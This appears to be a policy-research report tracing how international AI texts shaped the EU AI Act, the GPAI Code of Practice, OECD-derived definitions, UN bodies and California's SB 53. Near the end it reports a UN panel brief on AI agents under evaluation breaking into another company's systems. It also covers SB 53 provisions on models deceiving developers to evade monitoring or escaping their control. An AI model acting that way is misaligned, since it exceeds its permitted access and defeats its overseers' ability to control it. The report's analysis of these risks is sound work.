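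Some of the risks listed in the recital do not fit the Act's definition of systemic risk well. Article 3(65) covers only risks that are specific to the most advanced capabilities. Kutterer points out that most of the risks in OpenAI's GPT-4 report had already appeared in smaller models, and bias, disinformation and threats to privacy are obvious examples. A developer could argue that the definition excludes these risks even though the recital mentions them. Kutterer also calls the definitions circular, because the Act defines systemic risk by high-impact capabilities, and high-impact capabilities by comparison with whichever models are most advanced.

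The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities may come from the Bletchley Declaration. It covers capabilities that "match or exceed" those recorded in the most advanced models, which is nearly the Declaration's wording for frontier AI. If so, this matters more than the recital, because the definition is in an article and has legal force. The phrase appears in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note dated 28 November in which Spain, then chairing the Council, set out a compromise for the final talks. However, both texts could plausibly have drawn on the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that had described frontier models in similar terms since July 2023. Kutterer connects the Act's definition with the Forum.

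EU legislators made this moving standard usable by adding a threshold of computing power, which came from neither the G7 nor Bletchley. According to Kutterer, a research centre on AI governance suggested regulating by computing power, and a well-known paper of July 2023 gave 10^26 operations as an example. Negotiators considered thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26. The threshold was 10^26 in the Spanish note and 10^25 in the draft eight days later.

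### From the recital to the Code of Practice

The list could also affect companies through the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which explains how developers can meet their duties. Under Recital 116 of the Act, the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI for the European Commission, should encourage codes "taking into account international approaches", and the codes should help establish a classification of systemic risks. Article 56(1) repeats the phrase about international approaches.

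The Code is voluntary, but developers of systemic-risk models who follow neither an approved code nor a European standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" under Article 55 (updated text reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*). Developers of these models therefore have a practical reason to deal with any risk named in the Code.

Independent experts wrote the Code in four versions, with comments from companies, academics and civil society groups. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, trace how all four classify risks. The first draft (November 2024) named six systemic risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. Each has at least a rough counterpart in Recital 110, although "automated AI research"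 is much broader than the recital's mention of models that train other models.

In the second draft, the experts divided the risks into two tiers. Nuclear risks and loss of human oversight were among those that developers had to address. Large-scale discrimination and threats to infrastructure, fundamental rights and public security became "additional risks for consideration". Critics objected that this ranking contradicted both Recital 110 and Article 3(65). Their argument from the recital was good, because it lists bias and critical infrastructure alongside weapons. Their argument from Article 3(65) was weaker, because although the article mentions fundamental rights, it is restricted to risks specific to advanced capabilities, which gave the experts a reason to treat discrimination differently.

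The experts kept the two tiers in the third draft, of March 2025, and gave the lower one an even more tentative name, "other types of risks for potential consideration in the selection of systemic risks". The final Code of 10 July 2025 has no such tier. Torchio and Goodger welcome this and conclude that the final version "does not distinguish between systemic risks". That is too generous. Signatories must always assess four named risks:

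- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

They must work out for themselves whether any other risk, such as a major accident or harm to mental health, is systemic. Discrimination is not among the four risks, and Torchio and Goodger ask the AI Office to add it to the Code's appendix in a later revision.

Three of the four named risks match entries in Recital 110, and the fourth, manipulation, is related to its entry on disinformation. The experts did not give bias, privacy or the chain reaction the same status, and they treated self-replication as a capability that might lead to a risk. If the recital had determined the Code's list, all eight entries would presumably have had equal status, so the experts seem to have chosen among them.

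The code's drafters might have chosen much the same risks without the recital. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) mentions international approaches several times, but its examples are standards and metrics from AI safety institutes and standard-setting bodies, not the Hiroshima Code or the Bletchley Declaration. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who had been writing about catastrophic risks from AI since 2023, was one of the chairs. Markus Anderljung, lead author of the July 2023 paper that suggested a threshold of 10^26 operations, was one of the vice-chairs. People with these interests would have known about loss of control without the recital. One passage in the draft, on "intentional and unintentional risks, including instances of misalignment", does echo Bletchley, but by 2025 this was ordinary language in the field.

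The recital's clearest effect on the Code was to give critics of the two tiers an official text to cite. Their objections may have helped end the tiers, but companies and governments were also pressing for changes, and the published drafts do not show which argument persuaded the experts.

### Did the 2026 amendments change anything?

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, amends the AI Act. It postpones the duties for high-risk AI systems, bans systems that generate non-consensual intimate images, and reduces paperwork for smaller companies, but it has almost no effect on the rules discussed here. In Article 3, it amends the definition of a safety component and adds definitions of smaller companies, but does not change the definition of systemic risk. It amends nothing between Articles 50 and 56, so Articles 51 and 55 are unchanged. Its own recitals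 explain the amendments and do not replace Recital 110.

One change, to Article 56(6), does affect the Code of Practice. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the duties in Article 55, after consulting a board of member states. Previously the AI Office and the board did this together. The amendment also removes the Commission's power to approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU, which was one way the Code's list of risks could have gained more legal weight.

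### Would the EU have regulated these risks anyway?

The negotiating record suggests that the AI Act would have regulated powerful models without either the G7 or the Bletchley text. The position that member states agreed in December 2022, days after the release of ChatGPT, already covered general-purpose AI but left the details for later. The European Parliament went further in June 2023. According to Kutterer, its position required developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build products, to identify and reduce any dangers they could foresee to the environment, to democracy and the rule of law, or to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Developers also had to involve independent experts and document any risks they could not remove. Both positions came before the White House commitments, the Hiroshima Code and the Bletchley summit.

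EU negotiators were also considering stricter rules for the most capable models before the G7 and Bletchley texts appeared. DLA Piper's *EU AI Act update* (2023) reports that on 24 October 2023 they seemed close to agreeing on these rules. The G7 published the Hiroshima Code on 30 October, and the Bletchley summit opened on 1 November.

The November negotiations over the AI Act are hard to reconcile with the view that the two texts pushed the EU towards regulation. Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk* describes a technical meeting of the Council on 9 November at which member states spoke against any regulation of foundation models, and which Parliament's representatives reportedly ended two hours early. DLA Piper dates the breakdown of the talks to the following day and attributes it to larger member states. Agence Europe's *AI Act, co-legislators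 attempt to reach agreement on foundation models* names France and Germany among the governments that preferred to regulate particular AI systems according to their risk. Italy took the same side. All three countries belong to the G7, and the week before the meeting they had agreed in the Bletchley Declaration that frontier AI might cause catastrophic harm, yet they tried to remove the part of the law that dealt with it.

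Their position was not strictly inconsistent, since the Declaration endorses a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation. The Hiroshima Code may even have helped opponents of regulation by offering a voluntary alternative. In the compromise of 28 November, the Council of the EU described the duties as "very limited" and proposed letting developers show compliance through "relevant self- or co-regulatory instruments", which could have included the G7 Code. The draft of 6 December omits that option.

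The Spanish note of 28 November already contains a definition of systemic risk, a tier of stricter rules and a duty to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks". It does not contain the list of risks from international approaches, although several of its recitals were still placeholders. The list appears in the European Commission's draft eight days later, under the label "Clarifying recital". The most natural explanation is that negotiators had already settled on the duty, needed to explain what systemic risks were, and took a list that the EU and its largest members had approved five weeks earlier. This would have avoided an argument shortly before they reached political agreement on the whole Act on 8 December.

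The drafts cannot show what officials discussed privately, and no drafter has publicly explained why the list went in. The G7 Code may have reassured a hesitant government that the EU was not acting alone. But while there is very good evidence of an effect on wording, the evidence of an effect on the decision to regulate is poor, and some of it points against one. On the day the Bletchley Declaration was released, Fortune (2023) described it as mostly "a pretty good snapshot" of what governments already understood about AI, which seems about right for the EU.

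The texts may have had a modest effect on which risks the Act mentions. Parliament's June 2023 list consisted of things to protect, such as health and democracy. Without the Hiroshima Code, the final recital would probably have been closer to that list and might not have mentioned models that copy themselves or train other models. Developers of the largest models would still have had to look for serious dangers of any kind, under the same article and threshold.

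## How far has OECD and UN wording entered national laws and strategies?

The OECD's definition of an AI system, which doesn't mention any dangers, is probably the most successful piece of wording in any nonbinding AI text. It entered the EU AI Act through Article 3(1), which determines what the whole Act applies to, whereas the G7's list of risks entered through a recital, where it creates no duties. Legislators in Colorado, South Korea, Peru and the US Congress have also used versions of the OECD definition, and diplomats have put it in a European treaty.

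### One definition in two versions

OECD governments agreed on their first definition of an AI system in May 2019, when most AI products sorted, scored or recommended things. It covered machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people. That definition fits a chatbot poorly, because a chatbot mainly produces text and its developers do not specify everything it will try to do. The November 2023 version added "content" to the outputs and dropped the requirement that people define the objectives.

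*Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and Tursman, 2026), a handbook for people who draft laws, reprints both versions beside several laws that use them. The table compares the two versions with Article 3(1), Colorado's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act. The Korean wording is from *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

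| Element | OECD, 2019 | OECD, 2023 | EU AI Act | Colorado | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "a given set of human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" | "any explicit or implicit objective" | "a given objective" |
| What the system does | "make" | "infers" how to generate | "infers" how to generate | "infers" how to generate | "infers" |
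| Outputs | "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | "content, decisions, predictions, or recommendations" | "predictions, recommendations, and decisions" |
| What it affects | "real or virtual environments" | "physical or virtual environments" | "physical or virtual environments" | "physical or virtual environments" | "the real and virtual environment" |
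| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness" | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" and "may exhibit adaptiveness" | not mentioned | "various levels of autonomy and adaptability" |

Article 3(1) follows the 2023 version except in the last row, where EU negotiators kept a phrase from the 2019 version. Christine Custis's handbook entry on the 2019 version lists Article 3(1) among that version's uses, but Article 3(1) takes little more than that phrase from it.

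The EU AI Act's *Recital 12* gives the EU's reasons for following the OECD. It says the definition of AI should be "closely aligned with the work of international organisations working on AI" for legal certainty, international convergence and wide acceptance. The timing is also consistent with this, because the OECD Council adopted its updated definition a month before the political agreement on the Act. *OECD updates definition of Artificial Intelligence*, a notice on the German computer law site CR-online, reported that the EU was expected to use it.

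However, the EU had helped to write the OECD definition it was copying. When the OECD explained its revision, it said it wanted to support "broad alignment" with work under way in the EU. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "bidirectional feedback loop", and earlier EU drafts support that description. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 already listed content among the outputs of an AI system. The European Parliament's position of June 2023 included "explicit or implicit objectives" and "physical or virtual environments" five months before the OECD adopted either phrase. Either the OECD took these phrases from the EU or Parliament's drafters had seen the OECD's work in progress. At least part of the match therefore comes from the EU's influence on the OECD text.

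Sun and colleagues reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and traced most of the definitions in them to a few sources. They found that the OECD's expert group had adapted its definition of an AI system from a university textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which describes an agent that perceives its surroundings, represents them, reasons and acts. The textbook was written to explain the field to students, so the definition the OECD adapted was not designed to support a particular policy.

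### Where else the definition went

The US National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 repeats the OECD's 2019 definition of AI almost word for word, then adds that AI systems perceive environments, abstract those perceptions into models and use the models to formulate options. The same three steps appear, in the same order, in the 2019 report of the OECD's expert group but not in the definition itself, so the drafters in Congress almost certainly worked from the OECD's background papers as well as the text that ministers adopted.

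Colorado's legislators used the newer wording in May 2024, changing little except to put the outputs in alphabetical order and leave out autonomy. Rumman Chowdhury, who wrote the handbook's entry on the law, thinks the definition comes from a draft of the EU AI Act and from the risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency. NIST's framework, published in January 2023, adapted its definition from the OECD's 2019 version, so "infers" and "explicit or implicit" must have come from either the OECD's revision or the EU text that shares its wording.

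Colorado applied the definition to rules that owe little to the OECD. Its law targets algorithmic discrimination, in which an automated system treats people unfairly because of characteristics such as race. Companies that use AI for important decisions about jobs, housing, loans or health care must manage the risks, assess the impact and inform consumers. By March 2026 the state had postponed these duties after complaints from industry.

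The clearest acknowledgement of the OECD is in the explanatory report to the Council of Europe's AI convention (Council of Europe, 2024), which says the treaty's definition of an AI system is "drawn from the latest revised definition adopted by the OECD". According to the report, the drafters used it because of the quality of the OECD's work and because shared terms help governments that apply several international instruments at once. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a legal commentary, quotes the treaty's wording as "may influence", where the OECD has "can influence". The treaty's effect on national law could still be small, because governments that ratify it must "adopt or maintain" measures to address AI risks, and the report explains that existing laws may be enough.

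Peru's AI law of July 2023 closely translates the OECD's 2019 definition, but replaces "machine-based" with "electronic-mechanical". The AI bill that Brazil's Senate approved in December 2024 follows the 2023 version.

Other legislators started from different definitions. A 2018 US defence law defines AI in five alternative ways, several of which compare machines with people, such as systems "designed to think or act like a human". Federal guidance on the government's own use of AI still used this definition in 2025. Other laws and bills avoid the term AI and regulate any "automated decision system", a phrase that also covers simple statistical scoring. Japan defines AI by the human abilities that it replaces. South Korea's Act has an OECD-style definition of an AI system, but it also defines "artificial intelligence" as the electronic implementation of human abilities such as learning, reasoning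 and understanding language. This second definition is very broad, since translation software did some of these things long before it used neural networks.

### Why governments copy a definition so readily

The obvious reason drafters reuse definitions is convenience. Cavello and colleagues interviewed legislative staff and policy drafters and found "striking repetition" in definitions, even among laws with very different goals. Drafters copied a definition whole, changed it slightly or combined two, often without knowing what the original authors had assumed.

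A company that sells software in thirty countries would rather work out once whether its product counts as AI, so it has a reason to ask those countries for the same definition. In February 2023 the Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI, commented on one of the Korean bills and recommended the OECD's definition. We would expect such lobbying if definitions spread through competition for business. It also shows that the OECD's wording can reach legislators through an industry group that finds it useful, without any official feeling bound by a Recommendation.

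The third reason is that the definition commits nobody to a policy, so governments that disagree about AI policy can share it. Presidents Biden and Trump used the 2020 Act's definition in six executive orders between 2023 and 2025. Biden's order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report safety tests to the government. Trump revoked that order in January 2025 and replaced it with one on removing barriers to AI, but kept the same definition.

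The quality of the wording seems to matter less to whether countries adopt it, despite what the Council of Europe's drafters wrote. Margaret Mitchell, a machine learning researcher who assessed the 2023 version of the OECD definition for the handbook, calls part of it "stunningly unclear". Engineers understand "infers" differently from other people, and the definition appears to cover traditional weather forecasting, which few people would call AI. Sun and colleagues make the more practical complaint that the OECD never drew a stable line between a model and a system, although the EU AI Act gives different duties to the providers of each. The laws that borrowed the OECD's terms have the same problem.

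Governments also do not always update their laws when the OECD revises wording they have borrowed. Nathan Walker, another contributor to the handbook, notes that the US statute still has the 2019 wording, which does not mention generating content. He thinks it covers generative AI anyway but wants Congress to amend it. The change would be easy to make, so its absence suggests that the OECD does not have continuing influence over American law.

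The OECD definition therefore passes the tests of timing, shared wording and citation, and passes all three easily in the Council of Europe's case. The hardest test is whether policy would have been different without the definition, and here its effect is probably real but small. The EU and Colorado would have needed another definition, and some borderline products would have been classified differently. Nobody has made a good case that either would have chosen not to legislate.

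### Japan: international norms in a law without penalties

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025. Article 13 requires the government to prepare guidelines in keeping with international norms. It does not name the norms, but Japanese officials chiefly had the G7's Hiroshima process in mind. National laws do not usually direct officials to soft law in general, and this one gives the G7 texts some legal basis in Japan.

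The duty falls on the government, however, so a company that ignored the Hiroshima Code would not break the Act. Companies must cooperate with government measures, and officials can investigate when AI harms people's rights and then offer guidance, but the Act has no penalties.

In April 2024, two ministries issued the AI Guidelines for Business, which are more detailed but also voluntary. In them, the ministries ask developers of advanced AI systems to follow the Hiroshima principles and Code of Conduct. The Code's effect in Japan was a section for advanced developers in guidance that covers AI businesses in general. Japanese ministries had been publishing voluntary AI guidelines since 2017, so they would almost certainly have produced another set without the Code.

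Japan also offers weak evidence of outside influence, because the texts its ministries cite came largely from Japan's own diplomacy. At a G7 meeting in 2016, it proposed the discussion of AI principles that later moved to the OECD, and it chaired the G7 when the Hiroshima process began. The texts may still have helped officials who preferred voluntary rules by letting them present that approach as the international standard.

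### South Korea: binding duties with mixed origins

South Korea's AI Basic Act is stricter and has a longer domestic history. Korean legislators began introducing AI bills in 2020, and the Act combines 19 of them, according to the OECD's policy database (2026). The National Assembly passed it on 26 December 2024. This process began three years before the Hiroshima Code and the Bletchley Declaration, so neither can have started it. The OECD Principles are old enough to have played a part, but the articles that set out the Act's purpose and define its terms do not mention the OECD or the G7.

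Korea's definition of an AI system appears to come from the OECD's work. It combines "a given objective" and the "real and virtual environment" from the OECD's 2019 version with "infers" and adaptability from the 2023 one. This mixture would make sense if legislators began the text under the first version and finished it under the second. The drafters may instead have taken the newer terms from the EU AI Act.

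South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, though the Ministry of Science and ICT promised to impose no fines for at least the first year. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the main requirements as transparency and rules for high-risk systems, and notes that the Act applies to companies abroad. The Act's own term is "high-impact" AI, which covers systems that could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in ten listed areas, with others to be added by decree. The listed areas include drinking water, nuclear facilities, loans and the assessment of young students. The OECD Principles contain no such list, but the EU AI Act has a similar one for its high-risk systems, so it is the more likely model.

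Article 32 is the part closest in subject to the G7 texts. It requires developers who train a system with more than a set amount of computing power to identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life cycle and prepare to respond to safety incidents. This wording may have come from the Hiroshima Code's first action, which it closely resembles, but Article 55 of the EU AI Act uses much the same verbs, and by late 2024 they were standard in writing about AI safety. The computing threshold did not come from the OECD or the G7, whose texts contain no such figure.

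### UNESCO: more members, fewer traces

UNESCO's Recommendation has not influenced national law more than the OECD's, although more governments backed it. Cavello and colleagues sort the definitions of AI in existing and proposed laws into four families, and none of them originates with UNESCO's text. The Recommendation describes AI systems at length as technologies that "produce a capacity to learn and to perform cognitive tasks", then lists methods they might use. This is reasonable in an introduction to the ethics of AI, but it would be awkward in a statute, where a court has to decide what is covered.

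UNESCO's main tool for influencing governments is the readiness assessment. Local experts work through a long questionnaire on a country's laws, institutions, economy, education, culture and infrastructure, consult officials and others, and recommend changes. This has advantages over a declaration as a way to change policy because it produces advice about one country and involves the officials who would carry out that advice.

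Chile is the example that UNESCO has publicised most. It was the first country to complete an assessment, and in May 2024 its government published a revised national AI policy and sent Congress an AI bill. UNESCO credited both to its recommendations. The order of events fits UNESCO's claim, and Chilean officials acknowledged its help, which is better evidence of influence than one or two shared principles.

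It is weaker evidence that Chile would have done nothing otherwise. Chile already had a national AI policy from 2021 that was due for revision after ChatGPT's release, and members of its Congress had introduced an AI bill in April 2023. The government's bill sorts AI systems into levels of risk, from unacceptable downwards, as the EU AI Act does, and its definition of an AI system is close to the OECD's. UNESCO may well have affected the timing and the consultation, but the text of the bill owes more to the EU and the OECD.

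Many other governments have completed UNESCO's assessment, but completing one does not mean that policy changed. A fair test would compare countries that completed one with similar countries that did not, looking at their budgets and laws several years later. No independent evaluation seems to have done this. Most claims of success come from UNESCO or from governments that worked with it, and both have reasons to describe the work as useful. The assessments are probably UNESCO's most promising way to influence countries with few officials who specialise in AI, but this judgement is based on how the assessments work, and there is little evidence of results to support it.

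### The General Assembly texts and the bodies they created

No national AI law seems to cite either the General Assembly's resolution of March 2024 or the Global Digital Compact. Timing alone explains this for several of the best-known laws. The European Parliament adopted the AI Act eight days before the resolution. Colorado enacted its law in May 2024, four months before the Compact. South Korea's legislators finished theirs three months after the Compact, but they had been working on the bills for years.

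The nonbinding Compact did lead to two new UN bodies. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* recounts how the General Assembly followed up the Compact's commitment with a resolution in August 2025 that created a Global Dialogue on AI governance and a scientific panel of 40 independent experts. Both were at work by the summer of 2026, within two years of the Compact. This is a clearer institutional result than most of the texts discussed here have produced, although both bodies can only inform or persuade national governments.

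The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. In September the co-chairs published a summary that repeatedly discusses the gap between rich and poor countries in access to AI, and the skills and computing power needed to close it. Human rights and child protection were also common themes. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis of the countries' statements by three legal scholars on EJIL: Talk!, found less agreement than the summary suggests. The EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in human rights law, while the statement of the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. The analysis identified universal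 access to AI as the only theme that might lead to commitments.

The scientific panel has been far more direct about danger. When it released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quoted its co-chair Yoshua Bengio as saying that science cannot guarantee that AI "will not cause catastrophic harm", whether by itself or through malicious users. The panel's first thematic brief, in September, examined an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) explains that the incident combined three conditions that researchers had long named for losing control of an AI system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue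 it and an environment that allows it. The panel warned that stopping this incident gave no assurance about more capable agents, though it did not predict a severe loss of control.

The brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. This is more useful to a legislator than anything on the subject in the Bletchley Declaration, because a regulator could test for each of the three abilities. But the definition represents only the experts' views, and governments did not endorse it by setting up the panel. The brief is also too recent to have shaped any law in force.

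The panel's definition may have its best chance of entering an intergovernmental text in 2027. The panel must present its findings at the second Dialogue, due in New York on 3 and 4 May. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the new co-chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, must also hold consultations to agree on "common understandings" about priorities before governments review the Compact in September. If the definition appeared in those understandings and then in a national bill, the borrowing would be easy to trace.

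### Did any wording about catastrophe travel?

Definitions have been adopted most widely, followed by principles. According to the OECD, leaders of the G20, which includes China, Russia and India, welcomed a set of principles drawn from the OECD's own in June 2019, a month after the OECD adopted them. National strategies now share many of the same principles, although similarity alone is weak evidence of where they came from. Neither the OECD's definition nor its Principles specifically mention catastrophe. The OECD's phrase about "unreasonable" safety risks could include catastrophic ones, but it also covers smaller hazards such as a faulty lift controller.

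The Council of Europe's AI convention is a useful test because its negotiators drew on several nonbinding texts. The explanatory report says they took into account the OECD Principles, the UNESCO Recommendation and the Hiroshima Code, among other instruments, and that elements of the Bletchley Declaration "inspired" the negotiations. They took their definition of an AI system from the OECD. Their list of "serious risks and perils" covers discrimination, gender inequality, damage to democracy, loss of dignity or autonomy, and repression by governments. It does not include the "catastrophic" harm mentioned in the Bletchley Declaration, though the list is only illustrative and its items are natural concerns for a human rights organisation.

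South Korea's government made a similar choice, although it had hosted the second AI safety summit. The introduction to its AI Ethics Principles of August 2026 does not mention mass harm or loss of control. It describes problems for individuals, society and humanity as a whole, and the problems for humanity are pressure on resources and the environment and the effects on future generations. It also mentions overreliance on AI, jobs, payment for creative work and disinformation.

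Most drafters have left out warnings that AI might cause a catastrophe, which give them much less to copy than a definition of AI or a list of steps for managing risk. The clearest exception is Recital 110 of the EU AI Act, which borrows a list of risks covering weapons, self-copying models and problems of control. South Korea's Article 32 may be another, if its duty to mitigate risks draws on the Hiroshima Code. Even then, the Code would have supplied only a procedure for handling risk, and legislators added the threshold that decides who must follow it.

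## Where did the catastrophic-risk wording in existing laws come from?

A few laws and official frameworks name catastrophic risk or loss of control. If that wording came from the Bletchley Declaration or G7 texts, it should be closer to them than to older or domestic texts.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is the best case to start with because its history is unusually well documented. State senator Scott Wiener had written an earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom then commissioned a report from a group of experts, and Wiener used it in writing SB 53. Legislative staff analysed both bills at length.

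### How SB 53 defines a catastrophe

The Act, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must also do one of three things:

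- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- commit a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the casualty threshold and the three kinds of conduct as four alternatives, but the Act requires both the harm and one of the three kinds of conduct. So the risk of a model escaping its developer's control without hurting anyone or destroying anything would not count as a catastrophic risk.

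A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and warn the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Critical safety incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. This describes a control problem much more precisely than anything in the Bletchley Declaration.

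### The findings came from scientists

SB 53 opens with legislative findings that explain its purpose, like the recitals in an EU law. Several of them repeat, almost word for word, passages from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom commissioned. For example, both documents contain the same sentence about how policymakers can "simultaneously protect consumers, leverage industry expertise, and recognize leading safety practices". The findings also cite the report by name.

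The finding on catastrophe has a longer history. It attributes catastrophic risks to "malicious uses and malfunctions", with hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples. Bommasani and colleagues list the same three risks in the same order and describe the evidence for them as incomplete but growing. They were summarising the International AI Safety Report of January 2025, written by Yoshua Bengio and 95 other experts.

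This is the best evidence of an intergovernmental contribution to SB 53. The British government commissioned the scientific report at the Bletchley summit, and 30 countries, the OECD, the EU and the UN nominated members of its advisory panel. But the summit contributed by starting a research project, and the scientists wrote the wording that California used. That wording appears only in the law's findings, which impose no duties on anyone.

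Bommasani and colleagues cite the Bletchley Declaration for its call for "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation, in a passage on why the law should not overburden companies. They also cite the Hiroshima Code and the commitments that companies made in Seoul on transparency and on protecting model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Because they clearly knew the Declaration, their decision not to use its warning about "catastrophic" harm is more informative than a missing citation usually is.

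### The definition came from earlier American texts

SB 53's definition follows the structure of SB 1047, which used the term "critical harm". The working group did not propose a threshold in deaths or dollars. The table compares the two bills with President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.

| Element | Executive order, October 2023 | SB 1047, June 2024 version | RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | SB 53, September 2025 |
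|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | no figure | mass casualties or, for some harms, $500 million | 100 people or $1 billion | more than 50 people or $1 billion |
| Weapons | help for non-experts with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | creation or use of the same weapons | creation or use of the same weapons | expert-level assistance with the same weapons |
| Autonomous conduct | not a separate entry | serious or violent felonies | crimes without meaningful human intervention | cyberattacks and listed crimes without meaningful human oversight |
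| Loss of control | evading "human control or oversight" | not a separate entry | not a separate entry | "Evading the control" of developer or user |
| Computing threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations and $100 million | 10^26 operations and $100 million | 10^26 operations |

The computing threshold came from the executive order. Its phrase "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations" is in SB 1047 and, unchanged, in SB 53. SB 1047 also copied the order's definition of a computing cluster, including the unusual phrase "transitively connected by data center networking". SB 53's entry on evading control may also come from the order, though the wording is less distinctive and the idea was common by 2025.

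The casualty figure in SB 53 changed late in the process. An earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gives the threshold as more than 100 people. No OECD, G7, UN or summit text contains a comparable figure.

The only clear trace of the OECD in the operative part of SB 53 is the definition of an AI model, which reuses the OECD's 2023 wording, including "explicit or implicit objectives". The definition begins with a NIST phrase, "an engineered or machine-based system", and SB 1047 has the same mixture. Wiener's drafters therefore used OECD wording, directly or through another text that had borrowed it, to define the technology, and took their description of the danger from American sources.

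### What the bill analyses cite

The fullest official account of SB 53's origins is the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), written for a hearing on 11 September. Committee staff write that the bill "draws inspiration from SB 1047, EU AI Act, and the Working Group report". They discuss the International AI Safety Report at length but cite no OECD, G7 or UN text and no summit declaration. In testimony recorded by CalMatters, Wiener also traced the bill to SB 1047 and the working group.

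G7 wording could have reached California through the EU AI Act, because Recital 110 contains the Hiroshima list. But SB 53 lacks the distinctive items on that list, such as models that copy themselves and the chain reaction that could affect a whole city. Staff mention the EU Act when explaining which developers the bill should cover, and there they quote the working group's report on the EU's computing threshold and the regulator's power to consider other measures.

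The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) names several nongovernmental sources for the bill. The oldest is the Asilomar Principles, which AI researchers and others drew up at a conference in California in 2017. One principle describes AI risks as potentially "catastrophic or existential". California's legislature endorsed the principles in 2018, before the OECD adopted its AI principles and five years before Bletchley. Committee staff also quote two open letters from 2023, one calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models and another comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

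The Bletchley Declaration may have played a very small part in this history. The analysis opens with a third letter, in which current and former employees of AI companies warn of "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems potentially resulting in human extinction". They add that governments have also acknowledged the risks, and a footnote in the original letter cites the Declaration in support. The legislature's staff repeat the employees' phrase about extinction to explain the purpose of SB 1047. The Declaration helped the employees show that their fears were respectable, but the phrase the staff repeated was much stronger than anything governments had signed.

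The missing citation is only weak evidence against an important role for Bletchley, because staff may have read the Declaration and preferred to cite Californian experts, who were more useful in persuading Californian legislators. Stronger evidence is that nearly every part of the definition has an earlier American source. Wiener also published an outline bill on frontier models, SB 294, in September 2023, seven weeks before the summit.

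### Advocates and companies

Advocacy groups probably did more than any international text to put catastrophic-risk wording into California's bills. A bill's sponsors in California are often outside organisations that propose it or help write it. SB 1047's sponsors included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. Encode Justice, a youth organisation concerned with AI, and Economic Security California Action sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53, and the Secure AI Project joined them for SB 53. These groups had reasons to want a law whether or not governments warned of catastrophe, although they could cite an official warning in their lobbying.

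Companies supplied much of what SB 53 requires developers to do. Senator Scott Wiener's office said the bill "codifies" voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes it as an attempt to turn such commitments into public accountability. Anthropic supported the bill and told legislators that the bill would formalise what it and many competitors already did. The requirement to protect "unreleased model weights" has an exact precedent in the White House commitments of July 2023.

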